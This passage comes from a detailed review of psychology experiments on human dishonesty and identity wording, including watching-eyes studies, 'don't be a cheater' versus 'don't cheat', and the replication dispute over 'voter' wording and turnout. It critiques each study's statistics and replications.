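| Grids reported, paid for each grid | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Grids reported, bonus for the top half | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Share who sent a false message | 39% | 53% |

Çıbık and Sgroi conclude that self-awareness reduces dishonesty when people act alone and increases it when they compete, but their figures support only part of this. Although people reported solving more grids in the matrix task when they were competing, writing about themselves reduced the number by 2.4 in the competitive version and by only 0.7 in the ordinary one. Self-awareness increased dishonesty only in the sender-receiver game, which differs from the matrix task in other ways. For instance, the experimenter offers the lie as one of two permitted messages, and the other player decides whether to act on it.

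Their explanation relies on a model by the economist Matthew Rabin. A person chooses how dishonest to be, *X*, and how much dishonesty to regard as acceptable, *Y*, so as to maximise

*U*(*X*) − *D*(*X* − *Y*) − *C*(*Y*)

The money brings her *U*. Any dishonesty beyond what she regards as acceptable causes discomfort, *D*. She can reduce the discomfort by persuading herself that more is acceptable, but this takes effort, *C*, which grows the further she moves from what she really believes. In this model, people can move the threshold from Mazar and colleagues' theory. Çıbık and Sgroi argue that competition makes this easier, because people feel that "all is fair in love and war".

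Suppose the burdens of discomfort and self-persuasion each equal half the square of the distance involved. Someone who overclaims by four grids will then talk herself into accepting two of them and feel bad about the other two. If self-awareness doubles the discomfort, she will excuse two-thirds of whatever she overclaims instead of half. But the total burden of overclaiming by any given amount will still be a third greater, so she will cheat less. Greater discomfort alone therefore can't explain why people sent more false messages. Thinking about their own record would also have to make the lie easier to accept, and the experiment didn't measure that.

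A bigger problem is that the researchers excluded people who wrote irrelevant text, 218 in the first wave and 337 in the second, but excluded nobody from the control group, which had nothing to write. People who type nonsense to get through a survey are probably also more likely than others to invent a high score. Removing them only from the writing groups would make writing seem to reduce cheating, especially in the second wave, where more than half of those asked to write were excluded. If the excluded people would have reported an average of 7.7 grids in the first wave and 9.8 in the second, writing had no effect on the low-pay scores.

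The exclusions explain the extra false messages less easily. Perhaps the people who wrote a proper answer also read the instructions more carefully and noticed which message paid better.

### Eyes above the honesty box

The best-known study of watching eyes took place in a university coffee room, where people paid for their drinks through an honesty box. In 2006, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported that people paid nearly three times as much in weeks with a picture of eyes on the wall as in weeks with a picture of flowers.

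The study measured the total money collected, so it can't show whether people who would have paid nothing began to pay or whether honest people became more generous. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) left it out of their meta-analysis, *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, for that reason. In *Bateson et al.'s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, Carbon and Hesslinger (2011) reanalysed the study, tried to replicate it, and concluded that overall the results did not clearly support an effect of eyes.

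Most later experiments tested generosity. Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled them in two meta-analyses, described in The Psychologist. One examined how much people gave in 26 experiments with 2,700 participants and found that eyes raised the amount by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations. The other examined whether people gave anything at all, in 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants, and also found no reliable effect. Northover doesn't regard this as the final word but thinks scepticism is warranted. In four further experiments, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues found no evidence that eyes affected people's moral judgements.

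Dear and colleagues looked at bad behaviour instead, pooling 15 experiments on littering, lying, bribery, bicycle theft and similar acts. They reported that watching eyes reduced the risk of such behaviour by 35 percent, but this figure is actually the reduction in the odds. If 30 percent of people would litter without the eyes, about 22 percent would litter with them, so the risk would fall by roughly a quarter.

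Little of this evidence concerns cheating. Dear and colleagues list four experiments on dishonesty, none of which found a reliable effect. Across the four, 68 of the 255 people who saw eyes were dishonest (27 percent), compared with 71 of the 237 who did not (30 percent). A standard pooled estimate puts the odds of dishonesty about 11 percent lower with eyes, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 41 percent lower to 35 percent higher. The overall reduction comes mostly from littering, along with one experiment on bribery, one on destroying another player's money and one on bicycle theft. The signs in the bicycle study also carried a police logo and a warning to thieves, so the eyes may not have caused the effect.

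PsyPost reports a study in which telling the truth conflicted with being generous, and a picture of eyes made people more likely to tell the truth. Dear and colleagues excluded the study because the lie was kind.

### Why the reviews disagree

Dear and colleagues think that watching eyes make people worry about their reputation, and that being generous improves a reputation less than people expect. They cite experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley, who described a man called Tom paying for a charity concert ticket. Readers thought him warmer if he paid the suggested price than if he paid less, but paying more than that did not make him seem any warmer. But almost any bad behaviour makes a person look worse. Watching eyes should therefore deter littering more reliably than they encourage giving.

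Where people were studied may also explain the difference between the two reviews. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, argues that pictures of eyes improve behaviour when people don't know they are in an experiment, few real people are around and most people wouldn't behave well anyway. Participants in a laboratory know that a researcher is studying them, so a picture adds little, and they tend to behave well already. Many of the littering studies meet these conditions but most of the generosity studies do not, so the two reviews differ in setting as well as in the kind of behaviour.

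The four dishonesty experiments favour Nettle's explanation, because lying harms a person's reputation, yet eyes had no clear effect on lying among people who knew they were in a study. But *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the largest review, doesn't clearly support either explanation. It pooled 216 results from 91 articles and found a small average effect of 0.12 on a scale much like Cohen's *d*. The effect didn't differ significantly by kind of behaviour or type of experiment.

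Even if Nettle is right, the watching-eyes effect can't explain why people in private laboratory tasks cheat so little. If participants already feel watched, some of the restraint that researchers attribute to self-image may come from concern for reputation.

### Oneself against an observer

Bašić and Quercia (2020), in *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying*, directly compared the effects of self-awareness and observation on lying, and believe they were the first to do so. They used Falk's video method and the private die roll from the Zurich experiment. In their first experiment, with 531 people, some saw their own face on the screen and some saw a newsreader. Others saw another participant, who was watching them and their screen but couldn't see the die.

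In the second experiment, 306 people rolled a virtual die during a video call with an experimenter, who again couldn't see the result. The experimenter could see every participant, but half of the participants saw mainly themselves on the screen and half saw mainly the experimenter. An honest group would report an average of 3.5.

| What people saw | Average report |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: newsreader | 4.70 |
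| Experiment 1: own face | 4.62 |
| Experiment 1: the participant who was watching | 4.34 |
| Experiment 2: own face | 4.40 |
| Experiment 2: the experimenter | 3.99 |

People who saw their own face lied about as much as those who saw the newsreader. The video did turn their attention to themselves, since they wrote more about themselves when completing sentences such as "I think...". The result doesn't rule out a modest effect, but a reduction in over-reporting of more than about a third is unlikely.

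The observer reduced over-reporting by 30 percent compared with the newsreader, but this result was no longer significant at the usual threshold once Bašić and Quercia controlled for participants' characteristics. The gap of 0.28 between the observer and own-face groups could also be due to chance. The second experiment is a better comparison because the same two people were present in both groups and had the same information. Seeing the experimenter instead of oneself cut over-reporting by nearly half.

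Neither observer could catch anyone lying, but both could suspect it. When Bašić and Quercia described the task to 100 other people, those people thought someone who reported a high number was more likely to be lying, and were less willing to lend that person money or share a flat with them. Concern for reputation therefore explains the results well, but it may not be the whole explanation. Some people may find it harder to lie to a face than to a blank screen, regardless of what the other person thinks of them.

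On this evidence, a real observer reduces lying more than seeing oneself does. Pictures of eyes have not been shown to do the same, and the strongest evidence for mirrors is a small experiment from 1976. A more recent mirror study, *Employee's lying behavior and the role of self-awareness*, advises managers to remind staff regularly about ethics rather than rely on self-awareness.

An observer who sees only the report can still form an opinion of the person who made it. When nobody will ever see the report, people have no reputation to protect, and self-image is one of the few things left that could restrain them. The experiments that showed people their own faces suggest that drawing attention to self-image does little to stop a small lie about a die roll. Bašić and Quercia point out that such a lie hurts only the experimenter, so it may barely affect how people see themselves. In Falk's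 experiment, where taking the money meant causing somebody else pain, seeing their own face did change what people chose. Bašić and Quercia suggest repeating their comparison with a more harmful lie.

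## "Don't be a cheater" compared with "don't cheat"

A mirror makes people think about themselves, but they still have to decide what a small lie implies about them. Someone who falsely reports one coin flip as heads can tell herself that a bit of cheating doesn't make her a cheater. That excuse is harder to use if she has just read the instruction "Don't be a cheater." This noun wording names a kind of person, while the verb wording, "don't cheat," names an act. Both requests forbid the same behavior, and neither adds a penalty.

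### Why a noun might matter

The idea comes from research on how people understand categories. In 1999, the psychologists Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman described a character to children aged 5 to 7, either as "a carrot-eater" or as someone who "eats carrots whenever she can". According to Guo and colleagues' summary, children who heard the noun thought the trait would be more stable over time. Adults seem to think about themselves in the same way. In 2004, Gregory Walton and Mahzarin Banaji found that people rated their preferences as stronger and more stable if they had described them with nouns ("I am a Shakespeare-reader") rather than verbs ("I read Shakespeare a lot").

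If a noun suggests a lasting trait, a single lie becomes stronger evidence about the liar. According to the theory of self-signalling, people judge their own character by what they do, so the same lie could then do more damage to their self-image. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman is 90 percent sure she is honest. She thinks that 30 percent of honest people and 90 percent of dishonest people would add a false head to their total. If she adds one, she should now be only 75 percent sure that she is honest. But if the word "cheater" leads her to think that only 5 percent of honest people would do it, the same lie should leave her only 33 percent sure.

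According to the theory of self-concept maintenance, "don't be a cheater" would reduce how much people can cheat while still seeing themselves as honest, mainly by making the lie harder to excuse. It might also work as an ordinary moral reminder, but "don't cheat" should do that too, so the verb version is a useful comparison.

Testing a negative noun also helped to settle an argument among the researchers. Christopher Bryan had earlier found that people were more likely to vote after a survey asked them about being "a voter". Benoît Monin told Krakovsky (2012) that he suspected priming, in which a word makes people more likely to do what it brings to mind. In that case the word "cheater" should make people cheat more, whereas it should make them cheat less if they care about what they are.

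### Three experiments

Bryan, Adams and Monin, in *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater* (2013), ran three experiments in the United States. These were the key phrases:

| | Verb wording | Noun wording |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | "how common cheating is"; "whether you're cheating" | "how common cheaters are"; "whether you're a cheater" |
| Experiments 2 and 3 | "Please don't cheat"; "a small amount of cheating" | "Please don't be a cheater"; "a small number of cheaters" |

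In Experiment 1, a student approached people on the Stanford campus and told them that the study was about either "cheating" (the verb wording) or "cheaters" (the noun wording) at colleges. Participants then played the think-of-a-number game, which paid $5 for an even number. Of the 27 people who heard the verb wording, 14 claimed an even number (52 percent), compared with 6 of the 26 who heard the noun wording (23 percent). The researchers also asked 26 other people to think of a number with no money at stake, and only 5 picked an even one. If people honestly think of even numbers at that rate, about 40 percent of those in the verb group who had thought of an odd number lied about it.

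This result is fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more person in the noun group had claimed an even number. People also had to tell the student their number in person, so they may have worried more about what the student would think of them than about what they thought of themselves.

The other two experiments took place online, without an audience. Participants did the coin-flip task, presented as a test of psychokinesis, with ten flips and $1 for each reported head. The instructions asked them not to report heads when the coin had landed tails, because even a little cheating would make psychokinesis look real. The request, worded as either "don't cheat" or "don't be a cheater", appeared again in large red capitals on the page where they entered their results. Experiment 2 used 79 members of a university's online participant pool. Experiment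 3 used 99 Facebook users who had clicked on an advertisement, and added a group who saw no message about cheating.

| Average number of heads reported | Noun | Verb | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (79 people) | 4.88 | 5.49 | – |
| Experiment 3 (99 people) | 5.23 | 6.22 | 6.31 |
| Experiment 3 with fast finishers included (131 people) | 5.82 | 6.27 | 6.23 |

The noun group cheated less than the verb group in both Experiment 2 (Cohen's *d* = 0.46) and Experiment 3 (*d* = 0.71). In both experiments, the noun group's average was close enough to five, the average expected without cheating, that chance could explain the difference. Bryan told UC San Diego's *Do the Right Thing* that he had expected the noun to work better, but was surprised that he could find no cheating at all in the noun groups.

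Bryan and colleagues also concluded that "don't cheat" was completely ineffective, since people who read it cheated as much as people who saw no message. Experiment 3 is too small to show this. The "don't cheat" group reported 0.09 fewer heads on average than the group that saw no message, but the true reduction could plausibly be as large as 0.8, which would be about 60 percent of the cheating.

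The two versions also differ in meaning and tone. A "small number of cheaters" sounds like a few bad people among many honest ones, whereas "a small amount of cheating" could be something everyone does. People may cheat less when they believe cheating is rare, whatever they think of themselves. "Don't be a cheater" is also ruder, and might suggest that the researchers disapprove more strongly.

The published abstract, reprinted in *Does Cheating Make You a Cheater?* (2012), no longer mentions nouns and verbs. It describes the noun wording as "designed to highlight the implications of cheating for the actor's identity". That describes the aim reasonably well, but the experiments measured only what people claimed, not whether they were thinking about their identity.

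### The people who finished too fast

The last row of the table is the biggest problem with Experiment 3. Bryan and colleagues wanted to exclude participants who rushed, so they asked five colleagues to finish the study as quickly as possible while still reading the essential instructions. They used the average time, 3.09 minutes, as the minimum for participants, which would have excluded their fastest tester, who took 2.38 minutes.

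The rule removed 32 of the 131 eligible participants. The researchers also reported the results with a looser rule and with no rule. When they lowered the minimum to 2.38 minutes, the noun wording still did clearly better. But when they included everybody, the gap between the noun and verb groups fell from 0.99 heads to 0.45, which chance could explain, and people in the noun group now cheated too. Based on the averages, the people excluded from the noun group had reported about seven heads each.

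The case for excluding fast finishers is that somebody who skipped the instructions can't have been influenced by the wording, and somebody who took two minutes probably didn't flip a coin ten times. But inventing ten coin flips to earn more money is the kind of cheating the study was looking for, so excluding fast finishers also removes cheaters. This can create a difference between groups if it removes more cheaters, or worse ones, from one group than from another. Experiment 2 doesn't have this problem, because only five people finished too fast and including them makes the effect slightly larger.

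The spread of the noun group's answers in Experiment 3 is also a little suspicious. Honest people flipping coins should produce a standard deviation of about 1.58 heads, but the noun group's was 1.18. Bryan and colleagues considered whether people had typed in an honest-looking 5 without flipping anything. In their simulations, the standard deviation for honest groups of about this size usually fell between 1.16 and 2.00, so the noun group's result was just within the normal range.

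### Replications in Israel, the United States and Japan

Tomer Savir and Eyal Gamliel ran five experiments with Israeli and American participants, using die rolls, coin flips and the number game. Besides "don't be a cheater" and "don't cheat", they tested two positive requests, "be an honest person" and "answer honestly". Appeals to identity worked slightly better than appeals to behavior. Guo and colleagues give the overall effect as 0.17, compared with 0.80 for the original experiments.

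The positive wording matters for the theory because "be an honest person" names an identity without accusing anyone. If it works, the rudeness of "don't be a cheater" can't be the whole explanation. Savir and Gamliel thought positive appeals might even have an advantage, but the entry for their study in FORRT's replication atlas, *To be an honest person or not to be a cheater*, lists no attempt to repeat it.

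Guo and colleagues repeated Experiment 3 in Japan as a registered replication. Their 768 participants reported an average of 4.86 heads after the noun wording, 5.22 after the verb wording and 5.33 with no message. The difference between the noun and verb wordings was *d* = 0.22, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.39. As in the original experiment, results for the verb wording were not significantly different from those for no message.

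FORRT's *When cheating would make you a cheater* counts both replications as successful. That is fair for the direction of the effects, but they were much smaller than the original ones.

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small sample in the original experiment. Another likely reason is that the Japanese participants cheated less to begin with. With no message, they misreported about 7 percent of their tails, while the American Facebook users misreported about 26 percent. Eliminating all cheating would have produced a *d* of about 0.8 in the American experiment but only about 0.2 in the Japanese one. Noun wording could therefore have prevented the same share of cheating in both experiments and still produced a smaller *d* in Japan.

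The same reasoning suggests that luck inflated the Japanese result. The verb group averaged 0.22 more heads than an honest group would, so even a message that eliminated cheating could have lowered its average by only 0.22. The gap between the verb and noun groups was 0.36. The other 0.14 came from the noun group reporting fewer heads than a fair coin should produce, probably by chance, though a few people may have under-reported to look honest. If the noun group had averaged exactly five heads, *d* would have been about 0.13.

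### How many people a good test needs

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a study needs about this many people in each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The formula squares the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

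| If the true *d* is | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.71 (original Experiment 3) | 31 |
| 0.46 (original Experiment 2) | 74 |
| 0.22 (Japan) | 324 |
| 0.17 (Savir and Gamliel) | 543 |
| 0.13 (Japan, if the noun group had averaged five) | about 930 |

The original experiments had between 26 and 40 people per group, which is about enough to detect an effect of 0.71 but far too few to detect one of 0.22. If the true effect were 0.22, each experiment would have had only about a 15 percent chance of a significant result, and all three would succeed about once in 300 attempts. So either the noun wording had a larger effect in the American experiments, which is possible given how much more people cheated there, or the published results were selected in a way that exaggerates the effect. For example, the researchers may have run other experiments without publishing them, or chosen analyses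 that happened to favour the noun. The effect of the time limit in Experiment 3 shows how much one such choice can matter. The Japanese study, with about 260 people in each of its two groups, had roughly a 70 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.22.

### Weak points of the Japanese study

Guo and colleagues also used a minimum completion time, which excluded far more people. Of the 1,298 participants, 495 (38 percent) finished too fast. The researchers set the rule in advance, so they couldn't have chosen it to suit the results, but it could still have removed different kinds of people from each group. They report no analysis that includes everyone. Including everyone would erase the gap between noun and verb if the rule excluded the same share of each group and the excluded people in the noun group averaged about 0.6 more heads than those in the verb group. In the American experiment,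 the excluded people did differ in that direction.

Assignment to groups wasn't properly random either. The researchers posted the three versions separately on a crowdsourcing website and let each person take only one, a method they call "passive randomization". The groups may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to the wording, such as the time of day they looked for work.

Translation caused another difficulty. The Japanese noun means "liar", and the verb phrase means "don't tell lies", so the study compared "don't be a liar" with "don't lie". If the effect is real, this supports the theory by suggesting that the effect doesn't depend on one English word. But "liar" may be a harsher insult than "cheater", and 65 people in a preliminary survey found the noun phrase much less familiar than the verb phrase (*d* = 0.83). The noun phrase might work simply because people stop to read unfamiliar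 wording.

To check this, Guo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 800 people. Some saw "don't cheat" and then had to pick that phrase out of three options, which forced them to pay attention. They reported 5.25 heads, about the same as the 5.23 reported by people who saw no message. The researchers concluded that attention doesn't explain the noun's advantage.

I don't think the experiment settles this. No group saw "don't be a cheater", so the experiment shows only that paying attention to "don't cheat" doesn't help. It doesn't show that a strange phrase works for reasons other than its strangeness. There was also very little cheating to reduce. People who saw "don't cheat" without the extra task reported about 5.1 heads, which chance alone could produce. Michiko Asano, who reviewed Guo's *Stage 2 Registered Report*, objected that this kind of research depends on people in that group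 cheating. The researchers withdrew their original remark that the discrepancy was unimportant.

The second experiment also provides an informal check on the first. The same verb wording, on the same website, led to about 5.1 heads, compared with 5.22 in the first experiment. The first experiment's noun group, at 4.86, is only about 0.2 below that 5.1, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This comparison crosses two experiments, so it isn't decisive, but it is a reason to think the noun's true advantage is at the lower end of the plausible range.

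### Newer tests

No later study appears to have repeated the noun-verb comparison on a larger scale, and nobody seems to have tested it on real tax returns.

Khairina, Putri and Rahmi (2022), in *Am I A Cheater?*, gave 60 people in Indonesia one minute to solve up to 20 arithmetic problems, then asked how many they had got right. People who had read "please don't be a cheater" claimed an average of 7.1, close to the average of 6.8 that people had solved in a pilot study. The comparison group claimed an average of 12.0, and at least one person in it claimed all 20.

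Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even with 30 people in each group. But the description of the materials includes a verb version ("please don't cheat"), while the results describe a comparison group that received no such message. If the comparison group saw no message, the experiment shows only that a reminder worked, and "don't cheat" might have worked as well.

*Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance* (Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues, 2026) compared identity with other appeals in a much larger study, in which 1,232 people solved anagrams online for a reward. Most of them first saw one of 45 messages based on 15 psychological concepts. Some messages were about self-image ("What makes you, you?"), while others offered encouragement or mentioned how other people behave. The messages reduced the share of people who cheated on every item from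 33 to 19 percent and raised the share who never cheated from 53 to 63 percent.

Messages based on different concepts had almost identical effects, which suggests that appeals to identity work no better than the others. However, the study could have missed a modest advantage. It had at most about 80 people per concept, and comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.44 or larger, twice the advantage of noun wording in Japan. Also, none of the messages contained the direct accusation in "don't be a cheater".

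The pattern of cheating doesn't fit well with the theory of self-concept maintenance. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that appeals to self-image mostly affect people who cheat a little, because people who cheat on everything have already stopped worrying about how it reflects on them. In their experiment, the share who cheated on everything fell by 14 percentage points, while the share who cheated on only some items rose from 14 to 18 percent. Some people who would have cheated on everything may have cheated on only some items, while some who would have cheated on some items were honest. But each person took part only once, so the percentages can't show who would have changed.

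## Noun wording for voters and helpers

If a noun makes an act count as evidence of what kind of person someone is, it should both discourage cheating and motivate people to earn a label they like. Christopher Bryan and co-authors tested this with the words "voter" and "helper". The voting experiments are especially useful because other researchers repeated them with thousands of people and checked official records to see who had voted.

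### Small experiments with a large effect

For *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self* (2011), Bryan, Gregory Walton, Todd Rogers and Carol Dweck gave people a ten-question online survey about a coming election. One group read questions with a noun, such as "How important is it to you to be a voter in tomorrow's election?" The other read the same questions with a verb ("to vote"). Neither version included a request to vote.

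In the first experiment, 34 people rated their interest in registering to vote in the 2008 presidential election on a five-point scale. The noun group averaged 4.4 and the verb group 3.4. The other two experiments measured turnout. Among 88 Californians in 2008, 95.5 percent of the noun group voted, compared with 81.8 percent of the verb group. Among 214 people in New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, 89.9 percent of the noun group and 79.0 percent of the verb group voted.

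Gains of 11 to 14 points would be extraordinarily large. *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) reports that a piece of non-partisan mail raises turnout by about half a point, and a call from a live volunteer by about three. In the Californian verb group, 18.2 percent did not vote. If the noun caused the whole difference, it brought out three-quarters of the people who would otherwise have stayed at home. The percentages fit two groups of 44, with 42 voters in the noun group and 36 in the verb group, which would be a difference of six voters.

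Good Authority, a political science site, pointed out that the turnout experiments had no control group. The experiments compared the noun wording only with the verb wording, so in principle the verb questions might have discouraged people from voting, though it is hard to see why they would.

### The first large test

Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber, political scientists at Yale, ran the first large test with two colleagues. They used telephone surveys in the four days before the 2014 primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Among the 4,468 people who heard one of the two versions, turnout was 30.1 percent in the noun group and 31.1 percent in the verb group. The noun's true effect on turnout could plausibly be anywhere from a 3.8-point decrease to a 1.8-point increase.

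This experiment did have a control group, whose members answered a question about trips to the grocery store. Another group heard only a short, standard reminder of the election, which raised turnout by 2.1 percentage points compared with the grocery question. The noun survey raised it by 0.9 points and the verb survey by 1.3, and chance could explain either gain. So turnout in these primaries could be raised, but using the noun didn't help.

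People who heard the noun did give more favourable answers to seven of the ten questions. The noun may have made them care more about voting, but not enough to get them to the polls. Or "being a voter" may be easier to care about than voting in a particular primary. Either way, the answers are a reason not to rely on the first of the 2011 experiments, which measured only stated interest.

### Was it the wrong kind of election?

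Three of the four original researchers objected that nobody should expect the noun to work in an obscure primary. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) report in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that nearly half of the primaries were uncontested, and fewer than 10 percent were competitive enough to have attracted much public attention. They add that the original researchers had also asked people to imagine either a close race for governor or an uncompetitive primary, and being a voter meant far more to them in the close race.

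The objection is plausible, since few people would take pride in voting in a contest with one candidate. But Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Bryan et al*, noted that the 2011 paper hadn't mentioned this condition. They also made some points about the evidence:

- Efforts to raise turnout usually work less well in high-profile elections, because campaigns have already reached most people and many were going to vote anyway.
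- In districts where the closest primary had a margin below 5 percent, the noun group's turnout was only 0.2 points higher. With 829 people, the true figure could plausibly be from about 5 points lower to 5.5 points higher.
- Many people in the original researchers' own survey thought that voting in primaries was important. If the noun worked only on people like them, but as strongly as in 2011, it should still have raised overall turnout noticeably.

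Gerber, Huber and Albert Fang then tested the noun wording in better-known contests. For *Do Subtle Linguistic Interventions … Have Outsized Effects on Voter Turnout?* (2018), they surveyed 3,078 people online before the 2015 elections for governor in Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi and for mayor of Houston. They estimated that turnout was about 2 percentage points lower with the noun wording, a difference that chance could explain.

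### Twelve hundred analyses of one experiment

Gerber's team posted the 2015 data online. Bryan, David Yeager and Joseph O'Brien reanalysed them and reached the opposite conclusion.

They objected to the timing of the surveys, which ran from three days before each election until the polls closed. Nobody asked participants whether they had already voted. In Houston, 39 percent of all votes came in before the study began, so the wording could not have influenced those votes. They also objected to the statistical adjustments. The published analysis controlled for 95 background variables, many of which overlapped heavily, such as whether each person had voted in each of 15 earlier elections.

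Among people surveyed the day before the election, Bryan and colleagues found that turnout was 5.8 points higher with the noun, with no adjustments. But they could have picked that analysis because it favored their hypothesis, so they also ran a specification curve.

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. Researchers list the decisions that competent analysts might make differently, such as which days to include and which background variables to adjust for, and then run every sensible combination. Four choices of days and ten sets of variables, for example, would give 40 analyses. Plotting the estimates together shows whether most agree and which decisions produce the exceptions.

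These analyses all use the same participants, so 40 significant results are not 40 separate pieces of evidence. If the noun group happened to contain more keen voters, most of the analyses could come out significant at once. Researchers account for this with a permutation test. They shuffle the "noun" and "verb" labels among the participants, which breaks any real link between wording and turnout, and rerun all the analyses. After thousands of shuffles, they know how often chance alone produces results as strong as the real ones.

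| Analyses included | Number | Share significant | Median effect of the noun | Shuffles with a median at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bryan and colleagues considered reasonable | 270 | 51% | +3.6 points | 1.5% |
| The same, plus choices made by Gerber's team | 1,200 | 42% | +2.9 points | 2.4% |
| From the second row, only people surveyed one or two days before the election | 218 | 99% | +4.2 points | 0.8% |

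The exact set of control variables that Gerber's team used gave much lower estimates than any other set, whichever days were included. This is a serious criticism, because the choice of controls in a large randomised experiment shouldn't usually turn a gain of 3 points into a loss of 2. Adjusting for past voting would be right if the noun group happened to contain more regular voters. But an estimate that depends on one unusual set of controls is weak evidence that the noun has no effect.

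All of the significance tests in the reanalysis are one-sided, so they check only whether the noun raised turnout. Bryan and colleagues defend this by saying they were testing a published prediction, but one-sided tests make significance easier to reach. On a two-sided test, chance would produce a difference of at least 5.8 points in either direction about 7 percent of the time. The noun's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from lowering turnout by half a point to raising it by 12 points. Two-sided tests would also roughly double the percentages in the last column of the table.

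The last row deserves the least trust, though it looks the most impressive. The researchers narrowed the data to those two days after a machine-learning analysis had suggested that the noun worked then, so it isn't surprising that nearly every analysis of those days was significant. They had also argued that surveying people more than a day ahead extended the original experiments rather than replicating them.

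Replication Index (2019), a blog about the reliability of psychology research, likewise objected that the new result relied on a one-sided test of a subset of the data. It also criticised the original experiments, whose *p*-values (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong) were 0.044, 0.018 and 0.027, all only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. However large the true effect, a single experiment has at most about a one in three chance of producing a *p*-value between 0.005 and 0.05, so three in a row should happen less than 4 percent of the time. This suggests that the researchers tried several analyses or left out weaker results, although three experiments are not many to judge by. The post confuses the 2015 data with the 2014 study, but neither criticism depends on that.

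### The 2016 presidential election

*Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2020) reports a new experiment, which could settle more than another analysis of an old one. The researchers ran it during the high-profile 2016 presidential election. They registered their analysis in advance and surveyed 2,219 registered voters in seven states, including California and New Jersey, the day before the election. They excluded people who had voted by mail or absentee ballot in 2014, because a survey that late was least likely to affect them.

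Turnout was 75.9 percent in the noun group, 78.5 percent in the verb group and 77.8 percent in a control group that answered questions about shopping. True turnout with the noun wording could plausibly be anywhere from 6.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher than with the verb wording. That range excludes both the original 11 points and the 2.9 to 4.2 points from the reanalysis. Some participants had probably voted early, which would dilute any effect. But even if half of all participants had, a true effect of 4.2 points on the rest would average 2.1 points overall, which is still above the 1.4-point limit.

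These are the results of all five turnout experiments:

| Election | People in noun and verb groups | Turnout with verb | Effect of the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | 88 | 82% | +14 points |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 214 | 79% | +11 points |
| Primaries in three states, 2014 | 4,468 | 31% | −1 point |
| Three governors and a mayor, 2015 | 3,078 | 44% | −2 points as published; +3 in the reanalysis |
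| Presidential election in seven states, 2016 | 1,678 | 79% | −3 points |

A modest effect in close elections is still possible. In Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where forecasters expected a close result, turnout was 0.8 percentage points higher with the noun wording. Only 740 participants lived in those states, so the true effect could be anywhere from a drop of about 5 points to a gain of 6.5. Ohio showed a gain of nearly 11 points, which shrank to 5 after adjusting for participants' backgrounds, while turnout in California was almost 10 points lower with the noun wording. Chance commonly produces differences this large in groups of two or three hundred people.

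The overall effect is small even under assumptions that favour the noun wording. Suppose we leave out the primaries, because of the objection about context, and accept the reanalysis's figure of 2.9 points for 2015. Averaging that figure with the 2016 result, weighted by precision, puts the noun wording about half a point ahead, with a plausible range from 2 points behind to 3 points ahead.

Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026), in *Big if true*, use the dispute as an example of a wider belief that trivial cues can easily manipulate voters, which they think the evidence doesn't support. They side with Gerber's team, but note that it never directly answered all the criticisms of its 2015 analysis. They make two errors that don't affect their main argument. They swap the California and New Jersey effects, and they present the 2016 experiment as a response to the 2019 reanalysis, although the survey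 took place three years before the reanalysis and was published after it.

### When a helper fails

*"Helping" Versus "Being a Helper"* (2014), by Bryan, Allison Master and Walton, describes two experiments with 149 children aged 3 to 6. An adult talked to some of them about "being a helper" and to others about "helping". The children then had four chances to stop playing and help, for example by picking up spilled crayons. Those who had heard the noun helped more than those who had heard the verb, even when a different adult needed help. The verb group helped no more than children who had heard neither.

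Small children often fail when they try to help. Emily Foster-Hanson, Andrei Cimpian, Rachel Leshin and Marjorie Rhodes studied how 139 children aged 4 and 5 respond to such failures in *Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks* (2020). In the first study, children acted out helpful tasks that went well, such as pouring milk, and others that went wrong, such as spilling it. After the failures, children who had been asked to "be helpers" felt worse about helping than those who had been asked "to help". In the second study, children ran into real difficulties while helping, and the "be helpers" wording made them less helpful afterwards.

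Because the noun "helper" suggests a lasting trait, a child who was trying to be a helper and spilled the milk has reason to doubt herself, not just her skill at pouring milk. She also has reason to expect that her next attempt will go badly and to fear that it will count against her again, which she can avoid by not trying. Praise that uses a noun can have a similar effect. In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Affect Children's Motivation* (2007), Cimpian, Dweck and two colleagues found that mistakes discouraged four-year-olds more if they had earlier been told they were "a good drawer" than if they had been told they "did a good job drawing".

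Noun wording therefore makes both success and failure matter more to how people see themselves, so whether it helps depends partly on how often they fail. The backfire may not carry over directly to cheating, which is a choice rather than an accident like spilling milk. But someone who has already cheated might take "don't be a cheater" as a description of what she has become, and see less point in being honest next time. The noun-wording experiments on cheating couldn't detect this, because they didn't give people who had cheated once a second chance to cheat.

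### Labels to earn and labels to avoid

The failure of the "voter" wording doesn't show that the "cheater" wording must fail, because people have to act to earn the first label but only have to refrain from cheating to avoid the second. Someone who takes a survey on Monday also still has to get to a polling station on Tuesday, when the effect of the wording may have worn off, whereas participants in the coin-flip experiments saw the message again on the page where they entered their results.

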